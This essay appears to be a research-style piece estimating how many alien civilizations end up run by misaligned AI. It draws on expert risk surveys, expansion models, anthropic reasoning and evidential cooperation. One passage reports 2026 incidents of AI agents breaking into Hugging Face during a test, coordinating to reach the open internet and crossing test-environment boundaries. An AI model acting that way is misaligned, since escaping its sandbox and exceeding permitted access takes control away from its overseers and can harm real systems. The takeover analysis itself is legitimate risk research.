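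In the previous round, AI Impacts asked researchers how likely it was that future progress in AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species" (quoted in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, 2026). The median answer was 5% and the mean 16.2%, based on responses from 1,321 of the 2,778 participants (*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, 2024). In the newer round, the median doubled to 10%, while the mean rose only to 18.3%. Hanania, in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, gives quartiles for what appears to be the same December 2024 survey. A quarter of respondents answered 1% or less, and a quarter answered 25% or more.

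The mean is more useful than the median for an expected count, because treating every respondent as equally likely to be right means averaging their probabilities. If *p* were 18% everywhere, there would be one AI-run civilization for every four or five with evolved values.

There are good reasons not to rely on the exact numbers. Respondents gave even odds that machines would outperform humans at every task by 2042, but gave even odds of automating every occupation only by 2098, and Portfolio reports that AI Impacts can't fully explain the gap. Researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, since those companies publish less than they used to. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that such surveys may attract people who are optimistic about what the field can achieve. Results can also depend heavily on who responds. When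 the organizers of a public event on AI risk at Harvard put nearly the same question to their audience beforehand, the mean answer was 50.5%.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, considered a narrower case in a worked example from 2026. If companies develop AI at full speed through an 18-month takeoff period, in which AI improves very rapidly, the group puts the probability of catastrophe at 75%. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), which builds an economic model on this figure, defines the catastrophe as an irreversible loss of human control over AI, which is close to what we mean by a takeover. In the same example, the probability falls to about 40% if outside assessors estimate each company's risk and the government caps it (*Agreements Have a Clock*, 2026). Both numbers are the group's judgments, made for illustration.

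*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) cites two other estimates. In 2025, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt estimated a 75% chance of losing control to AI in a takeoff with almost no safety effort. In 2022, Samotsvety, a group of forecasters, estimated a 25% chance of a takeover by misaligned AI by 2100. The estimates are compatible because Samotsvety's also covers futures in which people are careful or takeoff never happens.

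Several researchers gave their views in September 2026, after a researcher resigned from the AI company Anthropic with a warning about extinction. Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment there, put the chance that AI causes human extinction within a decade above 10% (Los Angeles Times, *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?*, 2026). Geoffrey Hinton's figure was 10% (NDTV, *Will AI End Humanity?*). Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, gave no number but spoke of a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control very soon (Chivers, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*, 2026).

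Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute objects to such estimates in Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*, on the grounds that scientific claims have to be falsifiable. The newspaper Svenska Dagbladet asked 50 Nordic researchers and experts about the risk of AI causing extinction, or a comparable permanent loss of human control over the future, before 2050. According to Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof*, three mathematics professors put the risk at 60% to 80%, some respondents called it low, and others said nobody knows enough to estimate it.

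### Why these figures aren't quite *p*

The takeover share, *p*, is measured only among species that develop AI able to take control. Someone might give a low probability of catastrophe by 2050 only because they doubt that such AI will exist by then, and that estimate would be little evidence about *p*.

In his 2021 report on power-seeking AI, Joseph Carlsmith multiplied six probabilities to estimate about a 5% chance of an existential catastrophe by 2070, which he later raised to more than 10%. The first two were the probabilities that the relevant systems become feasible by 2070 (65%) and that people have strong incentives to build them (80%). The other four multiply to about 10%, so his original estimate roughly doubles if we consider only worlds where people can build such systems and have strong incentives to.

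Other mismatches make the published figures too high. An engineered plague could cause extinction without putting any AI in charge, and so could a misaligned AI that killed its makers and then broke down. In a Cybernews survey of 103 researchers in October 2026, more than four in ten put the chance of an AI-caused catastrophe this century at 10% or higher. But Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?* reports that 38% of the respondents saw malicious use by people as the main danger of the next ten years, so the estimates probably include some risk from misuse.

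Some widely reported numbers have almost no bearing on *p*. The 272 experts in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) judged that 18 of 24 AI risks had a more than 10% chance of catastrophic outcomes by 2030. But a catastrophe there could mean a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, and a species could suffer either while staying in control of its AI. Participants in an earlier Forecasting Research Institute tournament gave AI roughly a 3% chance of wiping out humanity by the end of the century, according to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*. That could be far below the chance of a takeover, because an AI might take control and leave people alive. The biologist and computer scientist Eric Xing argued to Scripps News that a deadly virus is very hard to manufacture. For the same reason, his argument counts more against one route to extinction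 than against takeover.

### Soares's guess about aliens

Few people have estimated this share. In 2022, Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, made what he called a wild guess that a third of technologically advanced alien species accidentally destroy themselves with misaligned AI. If he is right, and each of those AIs goes on to run a civilization, there are two civilizations with evolved values for every one run by AI.

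Soares is far more pessimistic about humanity. He already was in 2022, and in September 2026 he told Scripps News that he thinks the most likely outcome is that everyone on Earth dies. So expecting humanity to fail is consistent with Finnveden's view that AI-run civilizations aren't in a large majority.

Soares admits he doesn't have much of an argument for his figure. Alignment seems to him "hard but not that hard", and he guesses that a fair number of species are smarter, more coherent in their thinking or better coordinated than humans when they reach our level of technology. A hive-mind species, for instance, wouldn't need to rush. He sees many separate ways a species could be better equipped than we are, and every species has a strong interest in getting alignment right. He would have guessed lower than a third if humans, the only evolved species we have seen at this stage, didn't seem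 so determined to destroy themselves.

He also gave odds for how well the future would go depending on who controls it. If humanity somehow never builds superintelligence, Soares expects a 50% chance that evolved aliens end up controlling our part of the universe, a 30% chance that misaligned AI built by aliens does, and a 20% chance that humans do. He combined his expectations for each of these outcomes to get the following odds, which are also given as percentages.

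| How good the future is | Odds | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Strong utopia | 1 | 3% |
| Weak utopia | 5 | 15% |
| "Pretty good" | 7 | 21% |
| Conscious but "meh" | 5 | 15% |
| Unconscious and "meh" | 14 | 42% |
| Weak dystopia | 1 | 3% |
| Strong dystopia | about 0 | about 0% |

If humans build superintelligence and fail to align it, he expects a much worse result, by default a wasteland. He thinks evolved aliens would usually do better than such an AI, because processes more like our evolution would have shaped their values. The table therefore depends partly on his guess about who gets here first.

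The weights behind the table are more informative than the odds for counting civilizations. They imply 0.6 AI-run civilizations for every one with evolved values among the outsiders that might reach us, slightly more than the 0.5 implied by Soares's guess of one third. The difference may be accidental, since Soares calls his numbers very rough and says he would probably find some of them inconsistent on reflection. It could also be real if AI-run civilizations expand faster and so are more likely to arrive first.

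His optimism about aliens may be misplaced. A smarter species would probably invent AI earlier in its history, when its institutions might be no more mature than ours. Natural selection also tends to produce rivals, so races to build AI may be common wherever intelligence evolves. But even if every species faced the 75% risk that the AI Futures Project gives for full-speed development, there would be only three AI-run civilizations for every one guided by evolved values.

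### One shared difficulty or many separate ones

Soares's two estimates can differ because he thinks a species' prospects depend partly on its own traits. If they didn't, a probability for humanity would apply to every other species too.

Some of the difficulty of alignment is probably the same for every species. If powerful learning systems tend to develop goals that their makers didn't intend, the cause may be the nature of learning rather than anything specific to humans. Suppose only this shared difficulty matters, and you think there is a 20% chance that alignment is so hard that 99% of species fail and an 80% chance that it is manageable and only 1% fail.

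| Difficulty of alignment | Your probability | Species out of 1,000 that lose control |
|---|---|---|
| Very hard | 20% | 990 |
| Manageable | 80% | 10 |
| Average | | 206 |

Humanity's risk of losing control is then 20.6%, and so is your expected share of species that lose control. But you are certain that the true share is far from 20.6%, because either nearly all species lose control or nearly none do. Humanity's outcome would be strong evidence about other species. Your expected share would fall to about 1.2% if humanity kept control and rise to about 95% if it lost control.

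Now suppose that the technical problem is well understood and species differ only in how they handle it. Starting from the 75% figure for racing at full speed, *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* gives a 5.8% probability of catastrophe in its model if all developers follow a common rule instead. If, for example, 400 of our 1,000 species race and 600 adopt such a rule, about 300 of the racing species and 35 of the others lose control, so *p* is about 34%.

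The result is close to Soares's one third only because the example happens to have 400 racing species. If racing carried a 25% risk, as in the paper's more cautious case, the common rule would reduce that risk to 3.8%, and the same 1,000 species would produce about 123 takeovers. In either case, a forecaster from a racing species could be right about her own species' risk and still estimate twice the true share of species that lose control, if she assumed that all the others faced the same risk.

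Let *f*(*D*, *s*) be the chance that species *s* loses control when the shared difficulty is *D*. Humanity's risk is the average of *f*(*D*, humanity) over our uncertainty about *D*. The expected *p* is the average of *f*(*D*, *s*) over both that uncertainty and all the species that reach advanced AI. The two are equal if species' traits don't affect the risk, or if humanity's traits give it an average risk.

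Species that build advanced AI may be more reckless than evolved species as a whole, because some species may see the danger and decide never to build it. *p* excludes those species. But this doesn't tell us whether humans are more or less careful than the typical species that builds advanced AI, so it doesn't tell us whether humanity's risk is average.

Whether a species loses control presumably depends on both shared difficulty and local circumstances, so a single outcome would be only moderately informative. Suppose you initially consider every value of *p* equally likely, and treat humanity as a random draw from the species that reach advanced AI. Your expected *p* starts at 50%. By Laplace's rule of succession, it would rise to two thirds if humanity lost control and fall to one third if humanity kept it. In either case, you would expect species that share our outcome to be only twice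 as common as those that don't.

The incidents that developers and evaluators reported in 2026 are weaker evidence still, because they fell well short of a takeover. In July, OpenAI revealed that its models had broken into the AI company Hugging Face during a test, without the knowledge of the OpenAI researchers running it. Other developers soon disclosed similar incidents, and OpenAI and the independent evaluator METR later described how hundreds of agents had coordinated to reach the open internet, according to *Bloomberg* (via Insider.gr). *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) also notes cases in which frontier models crossed the boundaries of their test environments and affected real systems, though it cites other tests in which researchers had invented the companies and people involved. This evidence makes it harder to believe that AI on Earth will turn out aligned without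 deliberate effort. But the systems all come from one species, which trained them by similar methods on largely human data. Other species should expect the same trouble if the systems misbehaved because learning systems in general pursue success in ways their makers didn't intend, but the incidents are mostly evidence about humans if the cause was hurried testing under commercial pressure.

### Machines that still have their makers' values

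People who search for extraterrestrial intelligence often argue that most old civilizations are postbiological, meaning that machines have replaced or absorbed the creatures that first evolved there. This sounds like a very high estimate of *p*. The historian of astronomy Steven Dick argued in 2003 that other civilizations could be millions or billions of years older than ours, that culture changes much faster than biology, and that a culture able to improve its own intelligence will do so. The philosopher Susan Schneider later added that a species may need only a few centuries to get from its first radio signals to advanced AI. Any civilization we heard from would then probably have passed that point long ago.

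Neither argument requires that any species loses control to its AI. A species could deliberately become postbiological by copying its members' minds into computers or by handing its affairs to AI that shares its values. If all 1,000 of our species became postbiological, 900 of them in one of these ways and the other 100 by losing control, there would be nine civilizations with evolved values for every one run by misaligned AI. Dick and Schneider could therefore be right that nearly every old civilization is postbiological whether *p* is 10% or 90%.

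A very old civilization might still lose its original values. Over a billion years, machines that began as faithful copies of their makers could change gradually until they had values their makers would have hated. Finnveden's definition seems to count these machines as misaligned even though no takeover happened. In that case, *p* would understate how many civilizations end up in the AI-run group. However, a biological species' values could drift just as far in that time, and the definition doesn't specify how much a species can change before its civilization stops counting as evolved-valued.

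## Should civilizations be counted by head, by resources or by what we can observe?

A count by head treats a civilization confined to one planet as the equal of one that holds a thousand galaxies. For the purposes of cooperation they are far from equal. In Treutlein's formula, what you gain from another agent depends on how much good it can do for your values, and an agent with a thousand galaxies can make roughly a thousand times as much of whatever you value as an agent with one. So it is more useful to compare the resources that the two groups control:

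resource ratio = *R* × (average resources of an AI-run civilization / average resources of an evolved-valued one)

Finnveden uses the same weighting when he asks which values to promote, multiplying the power of the actors who share a value by how strongly their choices correlate with yours. Suppose ten times as many equally powerful actors share your idea of suffering as share your idea of a good future, but their choices correlate with yours only half as strongly. Work on reducing suffering then becomes five times as valuable relative to work on bringing about that future.

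Weighting by resources removes the puzzles about civilizations that split up or share control, because the number of pieces the resources are divided into no longer matters. It also simplifies the comparison with pre-AI civilizations. If we credit each pre-AI civilization with everything its successors will control, AI-run civilizations can't have more resources than the pre-AI group, because they are among those successors.

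### Models of expanding civilizations

How much a civilization ends up with depends on how far it can expand before it meets another. Hanson, Martin and colleagues (2021), in *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare*, model civilizations that they call "grabby". These expand at a common speed, visibly change the space they control, and prevent species like ours from arising there. The model needs three inputs:

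- **How the chance of a civilization grows with time.** If life has to get through *n* very unlikely steps, its chance of finishing them within a time *T* is proportional to *T* to the power of *n*. From the history of life on Earth, the authors take *n* = 6 as a middle estimate and 3 to 12 as plausible.
- **How common expanding civilizations are.** They treat the present as a typical date for one to begin.
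- **How fast they expand.** We see none in the sky. Slow ones would be visible for a long time before they arrived, while ones moving at nearly the speed of light would arrive soon after their light did. The authors infer a speed above half that of light.

Given these inputs, expanding civilizations already control 40% to 50% of the universe's volume, and each will eventually hold between 100,000 and 30 million galaxies. We could meet one 200 million to 2 billion years from now.

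The main argument for the model is that humans seem to have arrived early. With six hard steps, a planet that stays habitable for 50 billion years is about a million times as likely to produce a civilization as one that lasts 5 billion. If small, long-lived stars can support life, most civilizations should appear long after us. Expanding civilizations would explain our early arrival by filling the universe before later ones can evolve. But our arrival needs no such explanation if planets around those stars are uninhabitable.

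Center on Long-Term Risk's *Replicating and extending the grabby aliens model* treats eight quantities as uncertain, including the habitability of long-lived stars and the share of civilizations that expand. It describes two example worlds. Our observations are especially likely in the first. A total utilitarian, who wants the largest sum of welfare, should act as if they lived in the second if their decision theory counts the choices of their copies.

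| | Predicts our observations well | Matters most to the total utilitarian |
|---|---|---|
| Hard steps | 5 | 8 |
| Share of civilizations at our level that expand | 2.5% | 90% |
| Speed, as a share of light speed | 80% | 85% |
| Expanding civilizations per volume the size of the observable universe | 7,000 | 150 |
| Share of our future light cone that a civilization from Earth would hold | 0.1% | 31% |

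The future light cone is the region that anything leaving Earth could ever reach. Finnveden's 2019 paper *Quantifying anthropic effects on the Fermi paradox* models probes traveling at 80% of light speed and uses estimates of when Earth-like planets formed. The model implies that probes from Earth would be the first to arrive in only about 5% of the space they could reach.

None of these models separates AI-run civilizations from those with evolved values. The Center on Long-Term Risk points out that a misaligned AI might destroy its makers and then expand, in which case the Center's model counts the AI like any other expanding civilization.

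### What others would take if humanity stayed home

If humanity never expanded, other civilizations would claim some of the space it would have claimed, and the same models can estimate how much. Finnveden estimates that only we could reach about a third of the space we would reach first, so others would claim about two thirds, or more exactly 64% in his 2019 model. The Center on Long-Term Risk's model gives about 84%, measured from its published curves.

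To get these figures, you take each possible density of civilizations and work out what share of Earth's potential territory others would eventually reach. You then average these shares, weighting each density by its probability, the number of exact copies of us it would contain, and the resources that the copies' successors would control.

Including the copies makes a large difference, because under evidential decision theory (EDT) worlds with many copies matter more, and those tend to be worlds where civilizations are common. A causal decision theorist would leave the copies out, which would make the recovered share at most about 1% on Finnveden's model and 50% on the other.

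The estimates also assume that the first civilization to reach resources keeps them, and that few resources are wasted before a later civilization would arrive. Without us, intelligence might evolve on Earth again. Finnveden calculates that if there is only a one-third chance that it doesn't, the space that would stay empty without us falls from a third to about a tenth of what we would have reached first.

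A high recovery figure implies that the universe is crowded, but not how many of the other civilizations are run by AI. If AI runs half of the expanding civilizations and both kinds expand alike, AI-run civilizations would recover about half of what we left.

### Who gets more of a crowded universe?

Crowding by itself doesn't change the resource ratio. Suppose civilizations of both kinds start at random places and times, and are equally fast and eager to expand. The first to reach any galaxy is then AI-run with probability *p*, however many competitors there are. Doubling the density of civilizations halves the average territory per civilization in both groups. The resource ratio differs from *R* only if AI-run civilizations are faster, earlier or more eager to expand than those with evolved values, or better at taking territory from others.

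The volume a civilization claims grows with the cube of its expansion speed. In empty space, a civilization that expands at 99% of light speed claims (0.99/0.9)³, or about 1.33, times the volume of one that starts at the same time and expands at 90%. The ratio is about the same in a crowded universe. If equal numbers of fast and slow civilizations start together at random places, then by any later time 1.33 times as many fast ones as slow ones could have reached a given galaxy. The first to arrive is therefore fast about 57% of the time, or slightly less because slow civilizations can block fast ones.

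Larger gaps in expansion speed matter more. If one group expands at 90% of light speed and the other at 50%, the ratio of their volumes is 5.8. But Hanson and colleagues find that speeds below about a third of light speed fit badly with the fact that we see no alien civilizations. If both groups are common and visible, and neither is slower than that, speed can give one at most 27 times the volume of the other. It is also unclear why AI-run civilizations would be faster, since an evolved species with aligned AI could build the same probes.

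A species that hands power to its AI carelessly might begin expanding decades before a cautious one, but this would make almost no difference to the volume it reaches. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk, a civilization leaving Earth at half the speed of light would lose about 0.0000019% of its volume by waiting a hundred years. Even a million-year delay would reduce the volume by only about 0.02%. The loss is greater if neighbors are already on their way, but if they are 200 million years from meeting us, a million years is still only 0.5% of the time available. A head start of billions of years would matter a great deal, since the earliest civilizations usually end up the largest. But a gap that long would depend on when each species evolves, and there is no obvious reason why species that lose control to AI should evolve earlier than others.

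**Wish to expand.** Whether civilizations want to expand could matter far more than how fast they do it. A civilization that stays on its planet has almost nothing compared with one that holds 100,000 galaxies, so we can leave those that stay out of the resource count. If a share *a* of AI-run civilizations and a share *b* of those with evolved values expand at the same speed, the resource ratio is *R* × *a*/*b*. The table shows how each kind of difference would affect the ratio if *p* were 50%, meaning that the two groups had equal numbers of civilizations.

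| Advantage of AI-run civilizations | Resource ratio |
|---|---|
| None | 1 |
| 99% of light speed against 90% | 1.33 |
| 90% of light speed against 50% | 5.8 |
| Start a million years earlier | at most about 1.02 |
| All expand, against one in ten | 10 |

The formula sets no limit on the last kind of advantage. If *p* were only 10%, but every AI-run civilization expanded and only 1% of those with evolved values did, then 1,000 species would produce 100 expanding AI-run civilizations and nine with evolved values. The AI-run civilizations would control about 11 times as much as the others, despite being a small minority by head.

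Evolved species may not be much more reluctant to expand than misaligned AIs. The Center on Long-Term Risk expects a significant share of civilizations to expand whatever their aims, because matter and energy are useful for almost anything. Hanson and colleagues make an evolutionary argument that doesn't depend on what most members of a civilization want. On Earth, species and cultures have tended to spread into empty territory, and those that did so left more descendants. On this view, a species divided into many factions will expand if just one of them wants to leave and can't be stopped. A single AI with complete control could more reliably refrain from expanding if its goals were easy to satisfy. So civilizations with evolved values might even be more likely to expand than those controlled by misaligned AI.

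Conflict could also move resources between the groups. In all three models, a civilization keeps what it reaches first, at least in the calculations of how large each one becomes. If attackers had the advantage and AI-run civilizations were better at war, or more willing to start one, a count based on expansion alone would understate their share of resources.

### What our own existence tells us

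We can't observe any of these civilizations, but we do know that we exist and that we see an empty sky. Philosophers have proposed two main rules for drawing conclusions from such facts:

- Under the self-indication assumption (SIA), you reason as if you were a random pick from all *possible* observers. A hypothesis gains in proportion to the number of observers in your situation that it implies.
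- Under the self-sampling assumption (SSA), you reason as if you were a random pick from all *actual* observers in some reference class, such as everyone in a civilization at our level. A hypothesis gains in proportion to the *share* of that class in your situation.

The choice between SIA and SSA greatly changes estimates of how crowded the universe is. With its middle set of starting assumptions, the Center on Long-Term Risk finds that the probability that we are alone in the observable universe is less than 0.1% under SIA, but 85% under SSA with civilizations at our level as the reference class. Hanson and colleagues implicitly use the same version of SSA, but conclude that expanding civilizations are common. The results differ largely because of how the two analyses treat long-lived stars. If planets around these stars can't support life, we aren't early, and expanding civilizations are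 no longer needed to explain under SSA why we appeared when we did.

SIA often leads to extreme confidence. *Presumptuous Philosopher Proves Panspermia* considers universes in which life can spread between the stars. If these contain a billion times as many civilizations as universes where it can't, SIA multiplies the odds that we are in one by a billion, even though no one has found life in space. The title refers to a standard objection to SIA, in which a philosopher tells physicists that they don't need to run an experiment because the theory with more observers is almost certainly true.

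Neither rule changes our estimate of *p* unless *p* affects how many observers are in our situation, or what share of the reference class they make up. If 1,000 species reach our stage whether *p* is 10% or 90%, and their later history doesn't affect anyone else at that stage, SIA doesn't change the relative odds of those two values.

But a civilization's later history can affect other civilizations. Those that expand leave less room for new species to evolve and see an empty sky. The Center on Long-Term Risk finds that SIA therefore divides the prior probability of each value of *f*, the share of civilizations that expand, by *f*. In terms of the shares above, *f* = *pa* + (1 − *p*)*b*. If *a* and *b* are equal, *f* does not depend on *p*, so we learn nothing about *p*.

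Suppose instead that every AI-run civilization expands and that you started with even odds between *p* = 10% and *p* = 90%. The rule then gives these results.

| Evolved-valued civilizations that expand | *f* if *p* = 10% | *f* if *p* = 90% | Probability of *p* = 90% after SIA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| 50% | 55% | 95% | 37% |
| 10% | 19% | 91% | 17% |
| 0% | 10% | 90% | 10% |

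So SIA lowers the estimate of *p* most in the cases where AI-run civilizations have the largest advantage in resources. In the 10% row, their expected share of the settled universe falls from about 76% before the update to about 61% after it. The share stays above half because they hold more than half the space even if *p* is 10%.

SSA can instead favor frequent takeovers. Suppose the reference class includes every observer who ever lives, each evolved-valued civilization eventually contains a million times as many observers as a species at our stage, and AI-run civilizations contain none. People like us then make up nine times as large a share of all observers if *p* is 90% as they do if it is 10%, so even odds between the two values become nine to one in favor of 90%. This effect disappears if the reference class includes only civilizations at our level. No one has found a convincing way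 to choose the class, so it is hard to put much weight on either result.

### Grace's argument against an AI explosion

The researcher Katja Grace used SIA in 2010 to argue that a future AI explosion is unlikely. She was referring to an AI that rapidly gains power, escapes human control and reshapes much of the universe it can reach.

Her argument starts from what the economist Robin Hanson calls the Great Filter, which is whatever makes it so rare for lifeless matter to turn into a civilization that visibly spreads across space. The filter could come before our stage, if life or intelligence hardly ever evolves. It could also come after it, if civilizations like ours almost always die out or stay small. Compare two possibilities for a large region of space:

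- **Early filter:** one species reaches our stage, and it is certain to expand.
- **Late filter:** a thousand species reach our stage, and each has a one-in-a-thousand chance of expanding.

The early filter and the late filter both lead us to expect one expanding civilization, so an empty sky barely distinguishes them. But the late filter has a thousand times as many observers in our position, so SIA favors it by about a thousand to one. The Center on Long-Term Risk calls this "SIA Doomsday". Many disasters could serve as a late filter, including an engineered plague, but an AI that takes over and then expands could not, because it would be the kind of visible civilization that the filter prevents. Grace concluded that SIA makes such an AI less likely in our future.

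The argument applies equally to *aligned* AI, which limits its use in comparing the two groups. A species that keeps control and fills its galaxy with descendants would be just as visible as one replaced by a machine. So the argument counts against expansion of any kind, and it lowers *p* only to the extent that AI-run civilizations expand more often, as in the table above. It also doesn't rule out a misaligned AI that kills its makers and then stays home or breaks down.

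The premise about visibility is also open to doubt. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) argues that machines might spread without leaving signs that astronomers could easily detect, so our failure to see an expanding frontier is weaker evidence that there isn't one. Existing searches mostly rule out extreme cases. One survey of about 100,000 galaxies, cited by the Center on Long-Term Risk, found none in which a civilization was using more than 85% of the starlight. But Grace's argument can also work with a weaker premise. Even if we couldn't see distant machines, had they taken over the solar system we would probably either have noticed or never have evolved. The Center on Long-Term Risk runs its calculation once assuming that no expanding civilization is visible and once assuming only that we aren't inside one. Under SIA, it finds either way that we almost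 certainly have neighbors.

Someone who accepts ECL has a further reason not to act on Grace's conclusion. In the Center on Long-Term Risk's decision-based approach, total utilitarians weight each possible world by how many copies of themselves it contains and by how much their successors will control. If expansion is a thousand times rarer, there can be about a thousand times as many copies, but each is a thousand times less likely to have successors who control much. These effects cancel, so putting extra weight on worlds with little expansion doesn't change what a total utilitarian should do.

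Under ECL, agents who aren't exact copies of us also count. A reader's comment on *Quantifying anthropic effects on the Fermi paradox* compares the hypothesis that life is certain on Earth and absent elsewhere with the hypothesis that every planet has a 50% chance of life. SIA favors the first by two to one, because the first makes our existence twice as likely. But a total utilitarian who cares about all agents who reason as we do should give far more weight to the second, because it contains many more of them.

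Simulations could weaken the argument even for someone who simply applies SIA. An expanding civilization might run detailed simulations of species at our stage, perhaps to predict how the civilizations it will later meet are likely to behave. The Center on Long-Term Risk cites the philosopher Nick Bostrom's estimate that the resources of our local supercluster of galaxies could run 10²⁹ human lives per second. At that rate, using 10⁻¹⁷ of those resources for one second could produce as many people as are ever likely to live on Earth before our civilization starts expanding. If most observers in our situation are simulated, worlds with more expansion have more of them, and SIA's penalty on expansion can vanish. If AI-run civilizations ran many more of these simulations than civilizations with evolved values did, SIA would raise our estimate of *p*.

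## How does the number enter the case for cooperating?

Finnveden's model connects the size of the AI-run group to what we should do. It reduces our options to two. We can benefit our own universe-wide values by *x* units, or benefit the values of one randomly chosen distant civilization by 1 unit. The first option represents work that mainly serves our own values, such as aligning AI with them. The second represents work that helps many different values, such as making AI more cooperative toward other civilizations. If we are indifferent between the two at some *x*, then one unit of benefit to a random civilization's values is worth *x* units of benefit to ours.

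### From value overlap to a multiplier

We might care about a distant civilization's values even without ECL, because they could partly overlap with ours. Finnveden writes this overlap as *v*(*i*) for civilization *i*, which is 1 if we care as much about a benefit to that civilization's values as about an equal benefit to our own, and 0 if we don't care at all. If *f* is the average overlap across all civilizations, one unit of benefit to a random civilization's values is worth *f* to us, so we should favor our own values if *x* is greater than *f*.

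With ECL, our choice is also evidence about what others choose. The model assumes that every civilization we influence has the same two options, *x* units for itself or 1 unit for a random civilization. Our acausal influence on civilization *i* is *c*(*i*), so whichever option we pick, that civilization becomes more likely by *c*(*i*) to pick it too. Adding this up over all civilizations gives the value of each option:

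- If we favor ourselves, others become more likely to favor themselves. We value civilization *i*'s doing so at *x* × *v*(*i*), so the total is *x* × Σ*c*(*i*)*v*(*i*).
- If we help a random civilization, others become more likely to do the same. Each such gift is worth *f* to us, so the total is *f* × Σ*c*(*i*).

Finnveden leaves out the direct effect of our own choice, because it is negligible when there are enough civilizations. We should therefore favor our own values only if

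*x* > *f* × Σ*c*(*i*) / Σ*c*(*i*)*v*(*i*)

Without ECL the right-hand side was just *f*, so ECL multiplies the value of helping a random civilization by the fraction. The fraction is at least 1, because no *v*(*i*) is greater than 1.

Suppose there are a million civilizations, of which 100,000 share our values completely and the rest share none of them, so *f* is 10%. Our influence is 3% on each civilization that shares our values and 1% on each of the others. If we favor ourselves, we should expect 3,000 more civilizations with our values to do the same, which is worth 3,000*x*. If we help a random civilization, we should expect 12,000 more gifts to random civilizations, each worth 0.1 to us, for a total of 1,200. The two options are equally good when *x* is 0.4. With ECL, a unit for a random civilization is therefore worth four times as much to us as the 0.1 it was worth before.

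Finnveden then rewrites the multiplier so that its parts are easier to estimate. Let *a* be our average influence on civilizations weighted by how much their values overlap with ours, and *b* our average influence weighted by how much they don't. In the example, *a* is 3% and *b* is 1%. The multiplier becomes

1 + [(1 − *f*)/*f*] × (*b*/*a*)

Multiplying this by *f* gives the worth of a unit for a random civilization, which is *f* + (1 − *f*) × (*b*/*a*). The first term is how much we would care anyway, and the second is the extra reason ECL gives us. Forethought's *Project Ideas* also lists these as separate reasons to care how AI treats distant aliens. Because the terms are added, ECL makes little proportional difference to someone who already cares a lot about alien values, but it can multiply the concern of someone who cares very little.

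### Finnveden's guesses

To estimate *f*, Finnveden considers only evolved civilizations with universe-wide values. He gives a one-third chance that on reflection he would hold fairly simple values, such as a form of utilitarianism that cares about pleasure, and guesses that a third of those civilizations would then value the same thing. Otherwise he expects his values to be complex products of human history, and guesses that he would value benefits to other evolved civilizations at 10% of benefits to his own. Averaging the two cases gives

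*f* = ⅓ × ⅓ + ⅔ × 10% ≈ 18%

He admits that averaging is not obviously the right way to handle moral uncertainty. He feels "pretty clueless" about *b*/*a* and picks one third, which means that we influence civilizations that don't share our values a third as much as those that do. The multiplier is then about 2.5, so a unit for a random evolved civilization would be worth 45% as much as a unit for ourselves, up from 18%. In *Implications of ECL*, he says he would be surprised if ECL implied that we should give random alien values more than half the priority of our own, and 45% is just under that limit.

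He calls these numbers "terrible" and expects that more thought would lead him to a multiplier between 1.5 and 10. The table shows which inputs would put it in that range.

| Average overlap *f* | *b*/*a* = 1 | *b*/*a* = 1/3 | *b*/*a* = 0.1 | *b*/*a* = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 33% | 3.0 | 1.7 | 1.2 | 1.02 |
| 18% | 5.6 | 2.5 | 1.5 | 1.05 |
| 10% | 10 | 4.0 | 1.9 | 1.09 |
| 1% | 100 | 34 | 10.9 | 2.0 |

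The top of his range requires less overlap than he guessed. At 18% overlap, the multiplier is only 5.6 even if we influence civilizations with different values as much as those that share ours. The bottom of the range requires a *b*/*a* of only about 0.1.

The absolute level of influence doesn't appear in the table because only the ratio matters when there are many civilizations. *Cooperating with aliens and AGIs* (Chi and Aldred, 2024) illustrates this with a million agents, of whom 10,000, including you, have exactly your values. You are indifferent to what the others want. Each agent can produce either $1 worth of what it values or $3 worth of goods divided evenly among what all the agents value. Your choice makes each agent with your values 0.2 percentage points more likely to choose the same way, and each of the others 0.1 points more likely.

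Keeping the dollar brings your values about $21, of which $20 comes from agents who share them. Sharing brings about $30, nearly all of it from agents with other values. If both kinds of influence were half as strong, sharing would still bring more, about $15 compared with $11. But if your influence on agents with other values were only a third of your influence on those who share yours, as Finnveden guesses for civilizations, sharing would bring slightly less than keeping.

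So *b*/*a* matters a great deal, and it is disputed. Finnveden, writing about humans who disagree with each other, gives an argument for a fairly high ratio. The case for ECL looks much the same whichever universe-wide values you hold, he argues, so if you find it convincing, that should be evidence that people with different values will too. On the other side, he argues that most of our evidence about how people respond to such arguments comes from watching what they do, so our own choice may mainly be evidence about people especially similar to us, who may also share our values. Taking both arguments into account, he guesses that his decisions provide at least 10% as much evidence about people who don't share his values as about people who do.

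Others would put the ratio *b*/*a* lower. *Why I think ECL shouldn't make you update your cause prio* argues that whatever makes two agents' decisions correlate probably also shapes their values, though its author warns that it may not reflect his current views. *Why Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds might not be action-guiding* (DiGiovanni, 2025) sketches a model of decision-making in which agents plausibly correlate much more with those who share their values. If *b*/*a* were 1%, Finnveden's multiplier would fall from 2.5 to 1.05, and ECL with evolved aliens would hardly matter.

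A commenter on Finnveden's post also questions one of the two sources he cites on this ratio. That source recommends acting as if we correlate with agents who aren't exact copies of us. As the commenter points out, such agents could still share our values, so the source gives no reason to think that *b* is large compared with *a*.

### Adding the AI-run civilizations

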